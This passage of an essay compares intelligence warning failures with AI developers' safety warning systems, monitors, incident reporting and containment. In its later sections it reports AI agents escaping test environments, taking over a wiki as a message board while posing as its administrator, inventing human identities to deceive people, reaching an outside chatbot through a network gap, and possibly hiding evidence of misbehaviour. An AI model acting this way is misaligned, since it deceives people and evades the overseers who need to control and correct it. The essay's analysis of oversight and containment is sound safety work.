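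The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times in three weeks that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings went to every senior decision maker in the army and government. A sergeant in Unit 8200 separately wrote that the invasion plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me," according to IDA, an American research institute.

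The night before the Hamas invasion, Israeli intelligence noticed people in Gaza activating SIM cards. According to Israel Hayom (2024), an officer at Southern Command checked the activations against a list of warning indicators. As in 1973, officials had explanations for the warning signs. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that they explained away all five and did not brief the air force commander. The head of military intelligence knew of the signs but took no part in the night's assessment. Unit 8200 had chosen to focus on Hamas's senior leaders, so it was not monitoring the hundreds of devices that lower-ranking fighters switched on.

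The competing agencies were little help because they agreed with one another. Intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that the army, Shin Bet and political leaders all failed to consider a mass invasion because they believed Israel had deterred Hamas. They dismissed contrary evidence or reinterpreted it to fit that belief. The reforms did get dissenting papers to the right officials, but a warning of "a confrontation" could also have meant rocket fire, so a reader could have taken it seriously and still prepared for the wrong attack.

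Much of this account comes from agencies investigating themselves. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that Unit 8200's departing commander, Yossi Sariel, told 600 fellow commanders that the army's inquiry had overlooked root causes. Some leaders have defended themselves by saying they never received warning of an "imminent planned invasion". A Lawfare analysis calls that standard impossibly high for any intelligence service.

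AI developers have an advantage here, because their dissenters can demonstrate a problem as well as argue about it. A working attack on a developer's own monitoring system is much harder to dismiss as imaginary than an invasion plan is. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

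### Team B and the bias of outside challengers

Outsiders can also make an assessment worse. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let 16 outside experts, divided into three panels, use secret files to write their own estimates of Soviet power. The experts had some reason to distrust the agency, which Albert Wohlstetter had accused of consistently underestimating Soviet missile forces. The best-known panel, now usually called Team B, studied Soviet intentions under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

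Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. When Team B found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that one might already have been deployed unnoticed. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of the Cold War, later found that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its corrections always made the danger look greater. Pipes maintained that Team B had been right about Soviet plans to fight and win a nuclear war. Betts thought the two sides had partly answered different questions, since Team B described how Soviet officers would fight while the CIA's analysts asked whether Soviet leaders wanted a war.

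Paul Warnke, a former arms control official, blamed the choice of members, all of whom had made careers of viewing the Soviet Union with alarm. Joshua Rovner of the US Naval War College thought the idea was sound in theory, because outsiders can press analysts to explain their assumptions. But the administration let outspoken critics of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, decide who took part and how.

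Independent AI evaluators could be biased towards overstating risk or understating it. An organisation founded to study catastrophic risk will attract people who already worry about it, while one that needs developers' cooperation has a reason to go easy on them. METR's record doesn't look like Team B's, since METR has accepted Anthropic's low risk estimates several times while criticising the evidence for them.

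The better protection is for evaluators to publish enough for others to check their work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' current safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Evaluators should therefore act like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Outsiders could then recognise evaluators who are incompetent or overly friendly. Team B's conclusions leaked to the press while its evidence stayed secret for years, so the public could not judge Team B in this way. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic also falls well short of Cotra's ideal.

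Giving outsiders deep access also risks exposing the secrets they hold. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Money may be less of a constraint than before, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Yet Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement calling METR and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

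### Structured methods and numerical forecasts

Intelligence agencies also train analysts in methods meant to counter bias. In the best-known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In principle, this protects against something like the Conception, because evidence that fits every explanation gives the analyst no reason to prefer one.

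*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses on fifty analysts, who had to judge the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes. Half had just learned the method and used it, while the rest worked as they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Simple arithmetic helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging the answers of several analysts, reduced the error by 61%.

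Training in numerical forecasting has a better record. From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored a tournament to forecast world events, and researchers gave randomly chosen participants less than an hour of training in probability. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four years.

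Numerical probabilities also let an organisation find its own mistakes. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished likely events from unlikely ones well but expressed too little confidence. Nobody could have established this from phrases like "a real possibility".

AI forecasters already publish numbers and grade themselves, and they still missed the acceleration of 2026. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n forecasts leaves this fraction of one person's typical error:

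√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 25 forecasts reduces the typical error to a fifth of a single forecaster's if the errors are independent, but only to 72% if they have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more forecasters barely helps. When most forecasters base their estimates on the same trend line, their errors will probably be strongly correlated.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 50 independent disasters a 1% chance, most likely none will happen. But if the true chance of each is 3%, there is still a 22% chance that none will. Developers would learn more by having staff forecast frequent, checkable events, such as the next model's test results or the number of serious alerts next month. They should at least let staff give a low probability, which Anthropic did not do in its survey about replacing researchers.

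### Collecting the reports in one place

After Pearl Harbor, the United States wanted one organisation to see all the relevant intelligence, so it created the CIA in 1947. Three years later, events in Korea surprised American leaders twice. Putting reports in one place evidently isn't enough to prevent surprise. Commercial aviation is a more encouraging example.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. Flying has become much safer since then,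 though better aircraft and training make it hard to say how much the reports contributed.

Pooling reports can save a lot of time. If each of five AI developers sees the same strange behaviour once every ten months on average, any one of them will typically need 20 months to see it twice, while the five together will typically need four months.

AI developers had reports worth pooling in 2026. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and sometimes posed as its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before the public did. In another, agents that UK AISI was testing invented human identities to deceive people. Each organisation could treat its own case as a curiosity, but someone who had read all three reports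 would have been more likely to see OpenAI's case as part of a pattern.

Reporting is now partly a legal duty. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code sets deadlines from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

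These rules cover accidents better than early signs. In California, loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls is reportable only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Staff who noticed an odd message board in May 2026 would almost certainly not have been obliged to report it. OpenAI also applies its framework mainly to released models and covers internal ones only in some cases. The model behind most of the July intrusion was never meant for release.

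Voluntary disclosure fills some of the gap. Companies describe their safety practices through an OECD reporting scheme, but answers such as those in OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explain procedures and don't alert anyone to a particular event. OpenAI's own rules are more useful because any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the company's safety advisory group settles disagreements.

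In March 2025, METR asked the American government to prepare for mandatory reporting of large training runs and to measure how far leading developers relied on AI for research. METR later did much of that measuring itself, at one company that agreed to it. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about observed AI behavior. METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

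Cotra argues for public reports over private exchanges because competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details with one another, and so learn mostly from what each of them publishes. Public reports would also reach scientists who have no stake in faster development. But a detailed account of how an agent escaped can help attackers or rivals, so someone has to decide what to leave out, and at present the company usually does.

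### Preparing without a warning

Betts expected some warnings to fail whatever governments did, so he wanted defences that could survive surprise. The major nuclear powers built such defences during the Cold War by putting missiles in submarines, which an enemy could not destroy in a first strike. This reduced the need to fire as soon as a warning appeared. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American computers display a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked their other sensors and found no sign of one. A country that expects to lose all its missiles within minutes has much less time for such checks.

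Frelinger and Mueller apply this reasoning to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, 2026). They worry that states will take dangerous risks if they expect the first to build AGI to gain a lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that losing the race would not be a disaster. This strategy does not require forecasting when AGI will arrive, slowing its development or winning the race.

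The nuclear comparison is limited because planners knew roughly what a missile could destroy, and so what a submarine had to survive, but nobody can list everything a future AI system might attack. The strategy also mainly addresses hostile states, and resilient data centres could just as easily keep a rogue AI running. One way to choose among defences is to estimate the damage first. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the American government have severe AI risks priced in advance, as it already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

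OpenAI has done something similar internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before the model enters each new stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on a model's good behaviour. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, a protection that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning, and has its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find gaps first.

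Other measures speed up the response once somebody has noticed a problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test, and makes a convenient explanation less dangerous. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

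A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes an incident that soon tested the new rule. On September 20 an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped two and a half hours after that. If this was a top-priority alert, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

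OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a long discussion about whether to give the order could still delay it. The system stops the work automatically for one unmistakable sign, a model reaching the internet during training. Both measures depend on detection. METR warned in October that AI systems could begin to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and it wants developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

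OpenAI wants safety cases for training runs, which would require more than an absence of alarming results. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. However, people who already hold a governing assumption can write a safety case around it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that they had prepared it on the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

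### Faults that remain

| Fault | Most useful reform | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the wrong thing | Outside evaluators who publish their evidence | Companies control most of the access |
| Ambiguous indicators | Scored numerical forecasts | Catastrophes are too rare to score |
| Scattered signals | Shared incident reports | Legal duties mostly begin after serious harm |
| A governing assumption | Attacks on a developer's own safeguards | Outsiders may share the assumption |
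| Softened reports | Direct channels to leaders and the public | Leaders may disbelieve them |
| Late action | Automatic stops and containment | They bind only the developer that adopts them |

None of these reforms can make a leader act. Lawfare notes that Israel's prime minister, not a devil's advocate, makes the final decision on issuing warnings. Finkelman's order shows that even a decision to prepare can have no effect if nobody checks that it is carried out. Most of the methods in the table also fail against a danger that no one has imagined, although containment may limit the damage.

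Most of the reforms also came after the kind of failure they were meant to prevent, and OpenAI strengthened its controls only after July's break-in. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed that summer's training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic but wanted the next one to come "proactively". No company can arrange such a pause for its competitors, and leaders at both companies signed a letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow the whole field if necessary.
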